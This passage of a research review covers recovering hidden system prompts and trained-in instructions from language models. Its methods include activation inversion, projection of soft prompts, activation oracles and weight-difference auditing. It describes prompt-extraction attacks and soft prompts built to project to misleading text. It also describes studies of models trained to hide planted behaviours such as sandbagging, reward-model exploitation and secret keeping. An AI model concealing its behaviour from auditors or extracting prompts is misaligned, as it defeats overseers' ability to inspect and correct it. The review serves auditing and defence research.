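| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, middle layer | One of 4,112 tokens | F1 86.9 |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2 Small, last layer | 200 of 10 tokens | 97.5% recovered perfectly |

SipIt is the better method when the attacker has exact activations. On the same 100 prompts, it recovered all the text and took 0.65 seconds per token, while Słowikowski and Majewski's most accurate setting took 30.6 seconds. But the published tests of SipIt use short prompts, and a system prompt can have thousands of tokens.

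The result for the 4,112-token medical question shows that length alone doesn't protect a prompt. An F1 score of 86.9 means roughly one token in eight was wrong, and none of the long prompts was recovered exactly. A reader could still understand nearly all of the text, but a few wrong tokens could change a price limit or remove a "not".

Dong and colleagues also tested an attacker who can see the activations but not the weights. This attacker collects activations for their own texts and trains a second model to turn them back into text. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the attack reached an F1 score of 81.6. The team tried four defences, including rounding and added noise, and none stopped the attack without badly damaging the model's answers.

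The attacker can also tell when an exact recovery has failed. Słowikowski and Majewski ran each recovered text through the model and compared the new activations with the stolen ones. The difference was almost zero for correct texts and about ten billion times larger after a wrong token. An attacker who infers a prompt from ordinary answers has no comparable check.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover learned vectors

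The theorem compares sequences of tokens, and a soft prompt isn't one, because its vectors need not match any token's embedding. An attacker who applied SipIt to the activations at a soft prompt's positions would normally find no matching token at the first position. With full access to the server, the attacker could copy the vectors without using SipIt, but still wouldn't know what they mean in words.

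Different soft prompts can produce the same activation at a later token. A soft prompt of ten vectors contains 40,960 numbers, while the activation at one position of Llama 3 8B has only 4,096, and any continuous function from the larger space to the smaller one maps some different inputs to the same output. Słowikowski and Majewski saw a similar effect in practice, where their search sometimes settled on a vector that closely reproduced the activation but whose nearest token was wrong.

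Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1, no prompt exactly reproduces a steered model's activations. The result includes steering vectors made by difference in means. Someone could design a vector that makes one activation match another prompt's, but the activations would differ again at the next token.

They checked this on three small models with two steering vectors, one that stops the model refusing harmful requests and one that gives it an evil personality. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time on steered ones. When they accepted the nearest token instead of an exact match, they usually recovered the user's own message, which produced an ordinary, unsteered answer. An attacker who tried this on an application with a steering vector would recover the user's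 question and learn nothing about the developer's instruction.

The attacker could still recover a working copy of the steering vector, but not any text. If the server steers at one layer, the attacker can run the same message through an unsteered copy of the model and subtract its activation at that layer from the steered one. In the pirate example, the steered activation was (6, 5) and the original was (2, 4), so the steering vector is the difference, (4, 1).

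The proof also doesn't rule out a text that produces the same behaviour as steering, even when no text can produce the same activations. Mishra and colleagues showed a model 32 to 64 examples of harmful requests with answers, and it often stopped refusing, as the steered model did. But its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been without any examples.

### Looking up the nearest words

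The simplest way to turn a soft prompt into text is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest, a method called projection. Suppose "cook" has the embedding (3, 1), "chess" has the embedding (1, 4), and the soft prompt contains the vector (2, 2). The vector is 1.4 from "cook" and 2.2 from "chess", so it becomes "cook".

This example shows two weaknesses. First, the vector (4, 0) also becomes "cook", although it may affect the model quite differently from (2, 2). Second, the answer depends on how the attacker measures closeness. If they use the dot product, as some researchers do, (2, 2) scores 8 with "cook" and 10 with "chess", so it becomes "chess".

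Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading projection can be. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, and added a second goal to the loss:

loss = task loss + γ × (average squared distance from the embeddings of a chosen text)

The 62 chosen texts were unrelated to the tasks and included instructions for other tasks and random sentences. The researchers set γ to 0.01. In four of the five tasks, the projected words overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on average, while accuracy fell by no more than 2% compared with an unrestricted soft prompt. In the fifth, which classifies questions by the type of answer they need, the overlap was 86% and accuracy fell by 2.3%.

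One soft prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy but projected exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded the sentiment of film reviews but projected to a line of computer code. Soft prompts made to project to a correct description of their task lost about 1.6% in accuracy on average, almost the same as those made to project to unrelated texts.

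The researchers explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors around each token project to the same word, and that a deep network can respond very differently to small changes in its input. The effect also seemed stronger in larger models. On one sentiment task, accuracy fell by 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 but only 0.2% with the largest.

These soft prompts show that a readable projection is no evidence of what the vectors do. They were deliberately made to be deceptive, though, so they don't show that projection always fails on an ordinary soft prompt. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could offer customers a harmless-looking projection of a soft prompt that ranks job applicants unfairly.

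### Searching for a text with the same effect

Pape and colleagues tried projection on their own obfuscated prompts, which they had not trained to mislead anyone, and it revealed almost nothing. The projected text scored 0.24 to 0.26 for similarity in meaning to the original prompt, while random tokens scored 0.27. Most of the projected tokens were still the random ones from which training had started. This fits Khashabi's explanation, because training had found a working soft prompt close to a meaningless text. A relevant word such as "summary" occasionally appeared, but an attacker couldn't have known which words were relevant.

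They then assumed a stronger attacker, who has the vectors and the model and can run them as often as needed. This attacker adjusts the vectors to make the projected text more fluent while keeping the model's answers the same. The attack failed, with a similarity score of just 0.20, apparently because small changes to a vector rarely change its nearest token.

In the last version, the attacker stopped using vectors and searched directly for a fluent sequence of tokens that would produce the same answers. Similarity rose to 0.34, and the resulting text included the phrases "pirate accent" and "southern accent" but was otherwise mostly meaningless.

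That final search resembles the team's earlier attempt to build obfuscated prompts from ordinary tokens, in which words about pirates also reappeared. The search mainly uses the stolen vectors to generate answers and probabilities for the new text to match. An attacker could have learned about the accent from a single answer, so these fragments add little. The test would be more informative with a rule that rarely shows in ordinary answers, because an attacker might then learn something new from the stolen vectors.

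Cao's group had a similar result with steering, where an older inversion method recovered texts that were nearly useless as prompts.

### Making the model describe a soft prompt

Projection treats each vector as a separate word, but a soft prompt's meaning may depend on all its vectors together. The model combines them as it processes the input, so its later activations may be easier to interpret. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced a method called InSPEcT that uses these activations:

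1. The researchers run the model on the soft prompt and save the activations at one layer.
2. They write a second input that describes several other tasks and lists the possible answers for each. It ends with placeholder tokens, one for each vector in the soft prompt.
3. While the model processes this second input, the software replaces the activations at the placeholders with the saved ones.
4. The model continues the text. If it treats the saved activations as a task description, it should put them into words in the same format as the examples.

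One study tested whether text can be recovered from soft prompts, using Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each classification task, the researchers trained 12 soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors. They scored the descriptions recovered from these prompts on word overlap with a set of correct descriptions, and on the share of the task's possible answers that each description mentioned. The best descriptions reached an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1 and mentioned every possible answer.

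The second score doesn't penalise invented answers. One description of the news task correctly listed world, technology, business and sports but added politics, which wasn't a category. Several descriptions of a task with only positive and negative reviews included "neutral". The researchers counted these descriptions as accurate, and they do convey the task, but an invented rule in a description of a system prompt could mislead an auditor.

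Some descriptions were too unclear to be useful, especially early in training. The researchers also omitted one of the five tasks from their results because both the soft prompts and the descriptions were poor.

Descriptions were more accurate for soft prompts that performed better and for longer ones. If the link with performance also holds for system prompts, a developer who makes a soft prompt more faithful to the original text will also make it easier to describe.

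InSPEcT could also reveal biases that soft prompts had picked up from their training data. One dataset, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contains accidental clues because some words occur more often with one answer than with the others. As training on this dataset went on, these words appeared more often in InSPEcT's descriptions of the soft prompts. When a description contained such a word, the model also tended to overuse the associated answer. An auditor could use this to find a bias that would not appear in the developer's written instructions.

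All of these tasks had a short list of possible answers, and the examples in the second input showed the model what kind of description to write. A system prompt with a role, a tone and twenty rules doesn't have such a simple format. Ramati and colleagues did not test open-ended tasks, and Pape's group did not try InSPEcT on its obfuscated prompts.

### Asking about a learned word

A model may not need special software to describe a learned vector. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only its embedding, so the word works like a one-vector soft prompt inside an ordinary sentence. They trained a separate word for each of seven behaviours, such as flattery or one-sentence answers. Each training example contained a request for that kind of answer and an answer that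 fit, but no explanation of what the word meant.

They then asked the model to describe what the new word meant. To test the description, they used it in place of the word and measured how much of the behaviour it reproduced. On their scale, 0% is the model's ordinary behaviour and 100% is the level in the training examples. The table gives results for five behaviours and the average for all seven.

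| Behaviour | Learned word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked nearly as well as the vectors on average, but they failed badly for the word "like". This is an arbitrary detail of wording, similar to a system prompt's rule never to use a certain phrase. A description that captures an assistant's general manner could therefore miss the rules a developer most wants to protect.

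A description can also produce the behaviour without explaining it to a person. One of the model's synonyms for its word for one-sentence answers was "lack", which few people would guess means "be brief". Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

In another example, the model described the answers produced by the wrong-answer word as incomplete and incoherent, although the training examples were meant to be incorrect. The description still made the model give more wrong answers than the examples contained. The test shows that a text has the right effect, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to copy an application, but an auditor who wants to know what the developer intended needs more evidence.

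Hewitt and colleagues asked their questions in ordinary text, but when asking for synonyms they also controlled how the model's reply began, which many services don't allow. Their results make it more plausible that users could get a model to describe a soft prompt it can't quote. However, their questions named the learned word, and a user of an application can't refer to a hidden soft prompt in the same way. Each learned word also had only one behaviour to describe.

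### Decoders that answer questions about activations

Another approach is to train a separate model to interpret activations. Pan and colleagues introduced this in 2024 as LatentQA. They took conversations in which a system prompt gave the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate, recorded the activations, and trained a model to use them to answer questions about the assistant's tone or rules.

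Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the method with more varied training. Their decoders, which they call activation oracles, also learn to answer yes-or-no questions about texts and to predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. To insert an activation v, the software adds it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

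new h = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 2), h has a length of 5, so the software scales v to (0, 5) and adds it to h to get (3, 9). Steering uses the same operation, but here it gives the oracle something to interpret.

Some of the training activations come only from the user's message or the assistant's answer. Attention carries information from the system prompt to those positions, so the oracle learns to detect instructions without activations from the prompt itself. Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 took 10 hours on one high-end processor, which a competitor could easily afford.

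The test most similar to recovering a hidden system prompt used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that received an extra instruction in encoded form and had been trained to follow it without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For a secret word trained into a model's weights, the rates were 21% and 4%.

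An oracle that is right 59% of the time is useful for producing guesses, but an attacker can't tell from one answer whether it is correct. Checking whether several answers agree doesn't expose a mistake that the oracle makes consistently, a limit that also applies to extracted prompts.

An oracle's score is also hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. The injectivity theorem shows that the activations contain the information needed to do this. The follow-up also found flaws in the LatentQA conversations. Its improved recipe uses better conversations, takes activations from several layers and positions, and inserts them more strongly, but the researchers expect the largest gains to come from a better general training task.

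An attacker who wants a text prompt gains as much from an oracle that reconstructs the text as from one that interprets the activations. A soft prompt or steering vector has no text at that point to reconstruct, so success with text prompts doesn't guarantee success with learned vectors. The oracle might also reconstruct an answer in pirate speech and conclude that the assistant talks like a pirate, which anyone could tell by reading the answer.

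None of the four main tests by Karvonen and colleagues involved a soft prompt or a steering vector that replaced a system prompt. Their method should accept such vectors, since it is designed to take both activations and differences between activations. A good test would give an oracle the activations from an application with a hidden prompt, and give another model only the visible conversation. Anything the oracle got right more often than the other model would be information leaked by the hidden vectors.

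### Can a soft prompt stay readable?

A developer could try to train a soft prompt that stays close to readable text, instead of explaining one after training. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this requires faithfulness, meaning that the words nearest the vectors reflect what the vectors do, and scrutability, meaning that people can understand those words.

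They measure scrutability with perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4.

One method updates a soft prompt but always evaluates it at the nearest real tokens, which guarantees that the recovered text is faithful to the prompt. On yes-or-no questions with a small T5 model, an ordinary soft prompt reached 62% accuracy. The restricted version reached 38%, the same as no prompt, so training had failed.

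A method that chooses real tokens from the start was more successful. Adding a reward for readability lowered its accuracy on a task with positive and negative film reviews, from 81% to 71% with five-token prompts and from 78% to 69% with 15-token prompts. Guessing gives about 50%, so the five-token prompts lost roughly a third of their advantage over guessing.

The text hardly became more useful. A five-token prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", and neither has anything to do with film reviews. One longer prompt was mostly the words "Site" and "Manager" repeated. Repetition is easy to predict, so it improves the perplexity score without helping a reader.

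Patel and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between readability and performance. Their evidence is too limited for such a general claim, because they used very small models and the successful experiments changed text prompts rather than soft prompts. The results do show that perplexity is a poor substitute for a description of the task.

A developer replacing a written system prompt already has a good description of what the soft prompt should do, which these experiments lacked. They could train the soft prompt to stay near the embeddings of the original words, much as Khashabi's group did with unrelated texts. But anyone who stole the soft prompt could then recover those words by projection. An auditor would also still have to test whether the vectors do what the text says, since Khashabi's group made vectors that did one task while projecting to instructions for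 another.

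## Can instructions be recovered from fine-tuned weights?

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to write out about 14,000 tokens describing the character and values that Anthropic wanted it to have. Anthropic had used this text in training, not in the system prompt, so the model was reproducing it from its weights. The text became known as the "soul document".

Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, quotes Weiss's account of extracting the system prompt from Claude 4.5 Opus on the day of its release. Weiss knew that Claude models often invent sections of the system prompt, but one section seemed unusually specific, so he regenerated the answer ten times. The only difference he saw was one missing parenthetical remark.

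As with extracted system prompts, consistent wording suggests that the model is copying a text rather than inventing one. If the software samples tokens at random, a model must be nearly certain of every token to repeat a long text almost perfectly. Even a model that gives its preferred token a 99% probability at every step will produce the same 1,000-token passage only 0.004% of the time. But if the software always picks the most probable token, an invented text will also repeat exactly.

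Amanda Askell, who worked on the document at Anthropic, confirmed that it was real and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from example texts. She said the extracted versions weren't always completely accurate but most were "pretty faithful".

Anthropic published a full constitution for Claude in January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, so the extracted text is about 40% as long. Askell had said that Anthropic was still revising the document, so the difference in length doesn't show how much the extraction missed. To measure its accuracy, researchers would need the version used to train Opus 4.5.

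The model's training data may have repeated the same ideas many times. According to Anthropic's post *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to generate several kinds of training data, including texts that help it learn the constitution's contents.

Training on an instruction's text can therefore leave a copy that users can extract, much as they can extract a system prompt. Context distillation carries less of this risk because the developer removes the prompt before training on the answers. A few phrases may survive if the answers repeat them, but users would have to infer the rest of the instruction from its effects on the model's behavior.

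### Asking the model about itself

The simplest way to find out what a model has learned is to ask it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed that models trained to behave in a particular way can sometimes describe that behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues call this ability unreliable. The Qwen3 models they tested, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, described their trained behaviour less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better.

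This is a close test of distilled system prompts because Shenoy and colleagues made most of their trained models by giving the original model a system prompt describing a behaviour, such as playing down the dangers of a faulty car, and then training it on the resulting answers. The low success rate suggests that a user who simply asks a distilled cooking assistant about its rules will usually not get a correct description.

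### Secrets a model was trained to keep

A developer can also train a model to deny having certain information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made three kinds of model that use a secret without stating it. One gives hints about a secret word. Another gives advice that assumes the user is a woman or, in a second version, a man. The third follows encoded instructions in its input, so its secrets aren't stored in its weights. Tests of activation oracles, which are decoders that answer questions about activations, also used the secret-word and encoded-instruction models.

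A smaller model acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret. The most effective methods let the auditor choose how the secret-keeping model's reply began, or had that model write the user's side of the conversation. With these methods, the auditor correctly guessed the user's gender and the encoded instructions more than 90% of the time. The same methods largely failed on the secret word, which the researchers attribute to training that strongly suppressed the English word. The auditor succeeded more often when the researchers combined the methods with a change of language.

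The auditor was told what kind of secret to look for, had only two options for the user's gender and got five guesses at each encoded instruction. Someone investigating a real application may not know whether there is a secret. Many services also don't let customers control the start of a reply or have the model write a user's message.

Methods that read the model's activations also helped, but less. Refusing a direct question may not require using the secret, so the model's activations during the refusal may contain little trace of it.

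### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor who has the original model can look for what training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this in three steps:

1. They ran the original and trained models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and recorded the activations at the first five tokens, halfway through the layers.
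2. At each position, they subtracted the original model's activation from the trained model's and averaged the differences.
3. They translated the average into related tokens. They also added it to the trained model's activations, as a steering vector, and collected the answers.

One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its activation differences on web texts unrelated to cakes gave tokens such as "Culinary". When the difference was added as a steering vector, a request for a joke about a physicist produced text about cake baking.

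The researchers gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which tried to identify the purpose of the training. They tested the agent on 33 models, most of them trained on invented documents containing false facts. The table compares this agent with one that could only chat. Each question went to both the original and the trained model.

| What the agent had | Found the broad purpose | Found specific details |
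|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Both kinds of agent could compare answers from the two models, so the large advantage came from the activations. But even the best agent usually missed the details, which matter most to someone trying to reconstruct a system prompt.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the relevant part of the trained model's activations with the original model's. Predictions got worse on the training texts, but on unrelated text they improved in two of three models.

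Mixing in unrelated text equal to a tenth of the training set weakened the traces substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' descriptions no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially the small Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no detectable traces.

A distilled cooking prompt would probably leave a strong trace of its topic, which every user already knows. A rule about wild mushrooms would affect far fewer training answers and might leave almost no trace. How much of the change is visible also depends on the test messages. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a study of models trained on secret words, activations changed three to five times as much on messages related to the training as on neutral ones. An auditor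 who never mentions mushrooms could therefore miss most of the change.

### Comparing only the output scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid the need for activations by comparing the scores that the two models give each possible next token before softmax:

difference for token v = (trained model's score for v) − (original model's score for v)

Suppose a cooking assistant has been trained to follow a hidden rule to promote one brand of knife, and the original and trained models both receive the start of a sentence about the weather. The original model gives "sunny" a score of 8 and "knife" a score of −3. The trained model gives them scores of 8.1 and 1. It is still about 1,200 times more likely to write "sunny" than "knife", so a user would see nothing odd. But the score for "knife" has risen by 4, while the score for "sunny" has risen by only 0.1.

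The method repeats this comparison across many texts and counts how often each token is among those that rose most. It found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training text. On models with planted biases, it found tokens related to about a third of the biases without any prior information about them.

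Kocher and colleagues also grouped tokens that tended to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in computer code, the grouping mostly separated the two subjects.

The result is still a list of words rather than a set of rules. If the score for "knife" rises, the assistant may recommend a brand, warn about sharp blades or discuss kitchen equipment more often. An auditor has to test each possibility. They also need both models' scores for the whole vocabulary, which many commercial services don't provide.

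### Turning a weight change into a description

Another approach is to train a model to explain its own weight changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of small LoRA adapters, each making a model refer to a particular topic if the user's message contained a secret code. They then trained one more adapter, which they could add to any of these models to make it name its hidden topic.

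On 100 modified versions of Qwen3 4B that weren't used in training, the descriptions averaged 4.76 out of 5. Simply asking the models about their training scored 1.21, barely above the minimum of 1. The method could therefore reveal a topic without the code that activated it.

But when Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the codes, it got none of the 100 right on any of five models. They suggest that this may be like knowing what a program prints when given the correct password without being able to work out the password. If a system prompt were trained into the weights, an auditor might learn that the assistant promotes a brand of knife but not that it does so only when a user mentions sushi.

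*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) had more success with triggers. It used reinforcement learning to reward models for suggesting triggers that produced their planted behaviour. The models scored no more than 0.008 out of 1 for naming the triggers before this training, and between 0.54 and 1 afterwards, depending on the type. But to give the rewards, the auditor must already be able to recognise the hidden behaviour.

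Goel and colleagues' adapters also worked only on the kind of change they were trained to describe. One trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on models that had learned news stories. Shenoy and colleagues improved on this by using larger models, a much wider range of behaviours, and preference training that favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. With their adapter, Qwen3 14B correctly described behaviours that were absent from the adapter's training, but similar in kind to those it included, 77.3% of the time.

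They then tested the adapter on a harder case, a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scores a model's answers. Over 100 questions, the model's answers revealed two of its 52 exploitative behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. Training had directly taught the model 15 of those 16, and it had generalised to the other. None of its answers gave the overall aim of getting high scores. If this pattern holds for system prompts, an auditor might recover many separate rules but not the reason behind them.

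The adapter's main weakness is false reports, as it tended to describe behaviours used in its training even when a model didn't have them. Each description is therefore a hypothesis to test, much like an activation oracle's answer.

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, tried to reduce such inventions. They trained a copy of Qwen3 14B to describe changes they temporarily made to its weights, and included empty and random changes so it would learn to report when there was nothing to find. Given 100 attempts at each new change, it produced at least one correct description for 16% of behaviours and 2% of facts. In practice, an auditor wouldn't know which of the 100 attempts was correct.

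Some models can also interpret weights without special training. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes work by Takehi and colleagues in which leading models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, interpreted and changed a model's raw weights, written out as text. It is unclear whether this could work for a fine-tuned language model, because even a LoRA adapter with 4.2 million numbers would take many millions of tokens to write out.

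### Auditing models with planted behaviours

To test how well such methods work together, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people or AI agents to find it. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, human teams investigated a model with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its scoring system. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this aim. Goel and colleagues note that the teams weren't allowed to use the original model.

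Auditors did much worse in another 2025 test, by Taylor and colleagues. They had to identify which of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and, according to Kocher and colleagues, classified only one correctly. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter later gave a weak signal on the two models that did underperform. With the adapter, 33.0% of those models' answers described some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for models with other planted behaviours.

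AuditBench makes such tests repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on invented documents describing the behaviour. After this training, the models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

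The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and sometimes had an extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text | Control of the input format | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages | Control of the input format | 53.2% |
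| Auditor chooses how the reply begins | Control of the reply | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals. They worked well only when a helper model wrote a varied set of inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, it did about as well as with ordinary chat. Steering towards honesty made the results worse, because the models often admitted to problems they didn't have and the agent wasted time on false leads.

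With Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, the same kind of agent succeeded 59% of the time. They report that this is six percentage points better than the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for continuing plain text, which would reduce the lead to one point.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. When a model had learned from documents, letting it continue plain text succeeded 82.6% to 86.6% of the time. The "soul document" fits this pattern, since Anthropic had trained Claude on the text itself. For models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against admissions, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. These models most closely resemble one whose developer has distilled a system prompt into it and trained it to keep the prompt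 secret.

A conditional rule can still sometimes be found. One model behaviour, planted by training, was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely found it through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that used activations helped. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Both models had received the weaker training against admissions.

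### Why the original model matters

None of AuditBench's tools compared the trained model with the original. Without that comparison, an auditor has to pick out a small change from everything else the model can do. A cooking assistant built on Llama can also answer questions about chess and tax law, and any odd behavior might have come from Meta's training rather than the developer's.

An auditor who has both the original and the fine-tuned weights can subtract one from the other to find what fine-tuning changed. Suppose an original matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), and the developer merges in a one-row LoRA adapter with A = (1, −1) and B = (0.5, 2). The new rows are (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 1). The adapter isn't apparent from these numbers alone, but subtracting the original rows gives (0.5, −0.5) and (2, −2). Both are multiples of (1, −1), which is A, and the multipliers 0.5 and 2 are B.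 Anyone who has the original weights can therefore recover a merged adapter, possibly with slight rounding errors, but they still have to work out what its numbers mean.

The comparison doesn't always require the exact model the developer started from. Minder and colleagues also compared fine-tuned chat models with versions from before chat training. The differences then included the effects of chat training too, but the agent identified the purpose of the fine-tuning about as well as before. The test covered only five sets of false facts on two models, and a subtler change might have been harder to find.

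Anyone can download the original weights of an open-weight model, but normally only the developer has the fine-tuned version. An auditor who receives that version, or a thief who steals it, can make the full comparison. For a closed model, the provider has both sets of weights. A customer who fine-tunes it through the provider can usually query both versions but can't inspect the weights of either.

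Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release. Users normally can't get the fine-tuned weights either, but if they know which model an application is built on and can chat with the original, they can compare the two models' answers. The chat-only agent in Minder and colleagues' test did this with 50 questions, and it identified the broad purpose of the training 39% of the time and almost never the details.

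## What is lost when instructions cannot be read?

Anyone who obtains a text system prompt can read it in a few minutes, without a decoder, the original weights or hundreds of test questions. Users read prompts to find out why an assistant refuses a request or keeps recommending a product, and journalists check them for political or commercial slants. A platform that hosts other companies' applications can check their prompts for signs of fraud, and an auditor can compare a prompt with what the company has promised. Developers read their own prompts to find out why something has gone wrong.

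### Tracing Grok's faults

In 2025, xAI traced several faults in Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, to a few lines of text. In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and told it to show its reasoning. The reasoning it showed included an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that an xAI engineer blamed an employee for the change and said the company had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

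These users had in effect extracted the prompt. The weakness that lets a competitor copy a prompt also let the public find an instruction that protected the company's owner. If xAI had stored that instruction in a soft prompt, there would have been no text to extract, although Grok might still have paraphrased it.

On 14 May, Grok began inserting comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). The published versions contained mainly technical instructions for handling requests (heise online, *Manipulation of the system prompt*).

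The most serious incident came in July, when Grok praised Hitler. A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to its public prompt telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Journalists had reported this before the worst posts appeared, and the line was a plausible cause. After investigating, xAI instead blamed old instructions that a software update had reactivated for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

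xAI found the responsible lines by removing instructions and testing the results, a method called ablation. Its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, names three. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human in an engaging way. Those two look harmless, but xAI concluded that they had led Grok to echo the hate speech in some threads. Reading a prompt can therefore reveal what a developer asked for without showing what the model will do.

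Ablation works well on text because a developer can delete one sentence and leave the others unchanged. If a 20-sentence prompt causes a fault, they can make 20 versions, each missing one sentence, send the same messages to each, and see which deletion stops the fault. With a soft prompt, they would have to delete each sentence from the source text and train new vectors for each version. Prompt obfuscation took 39 minutes per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B in Yang's LeakBench tests, so 20 versions would take 13 hours. The new vectors would also differ from the old ones in ways unrelated to the deleted sentence, which would make the results harder to interpret.

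The developer could avoid this by running the ablation on the source text, but only if the text also produces the fault. If training the vectors introduced the fault, the developer would find no sentence that causes it.

### Published prompts and the prompts in use

Publishing a prompt helps outsiders only if the application uses the published version. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that the line about political correctness never appeared in xAI's published prompts. xAI updated its public copy by hand, and Willison recommends publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

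With text, anyone with access to the server can easily solve this problem by checking whether the two versions are identical. Users can try to extract the prompt in use and compare it, but this is less reliable. When Grok 4 Heavy appeared to withhold its prompt, Willison could not tell whether xAI had blocked the request or the interface had failed to display the text. Another user obtained a prompt, but the model might have found it through a web search.

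Few AI companies publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight and found that only Anthropic and xAI did. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, and it keeps a public log of changes. If Claude starts behaving differently, a user can check whether the prompt changed at the same time. But the published text leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, and Anthropic's commitment to publish prompts does not cover applications that other developers build on Claude.

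xAI later dealt with another fault in two ways that differ greatly in how much outsiders can check. Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's views before answering contested questions. MediaPost, in *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, reports that xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead, and published the new text. xAI also planned to correct the behaviour in the model itself, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. Anyone can read the instruction and judge whether it is reasonable, but a change to the weights offers them nothing to read.

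### Would disclosure rules cover a vector?

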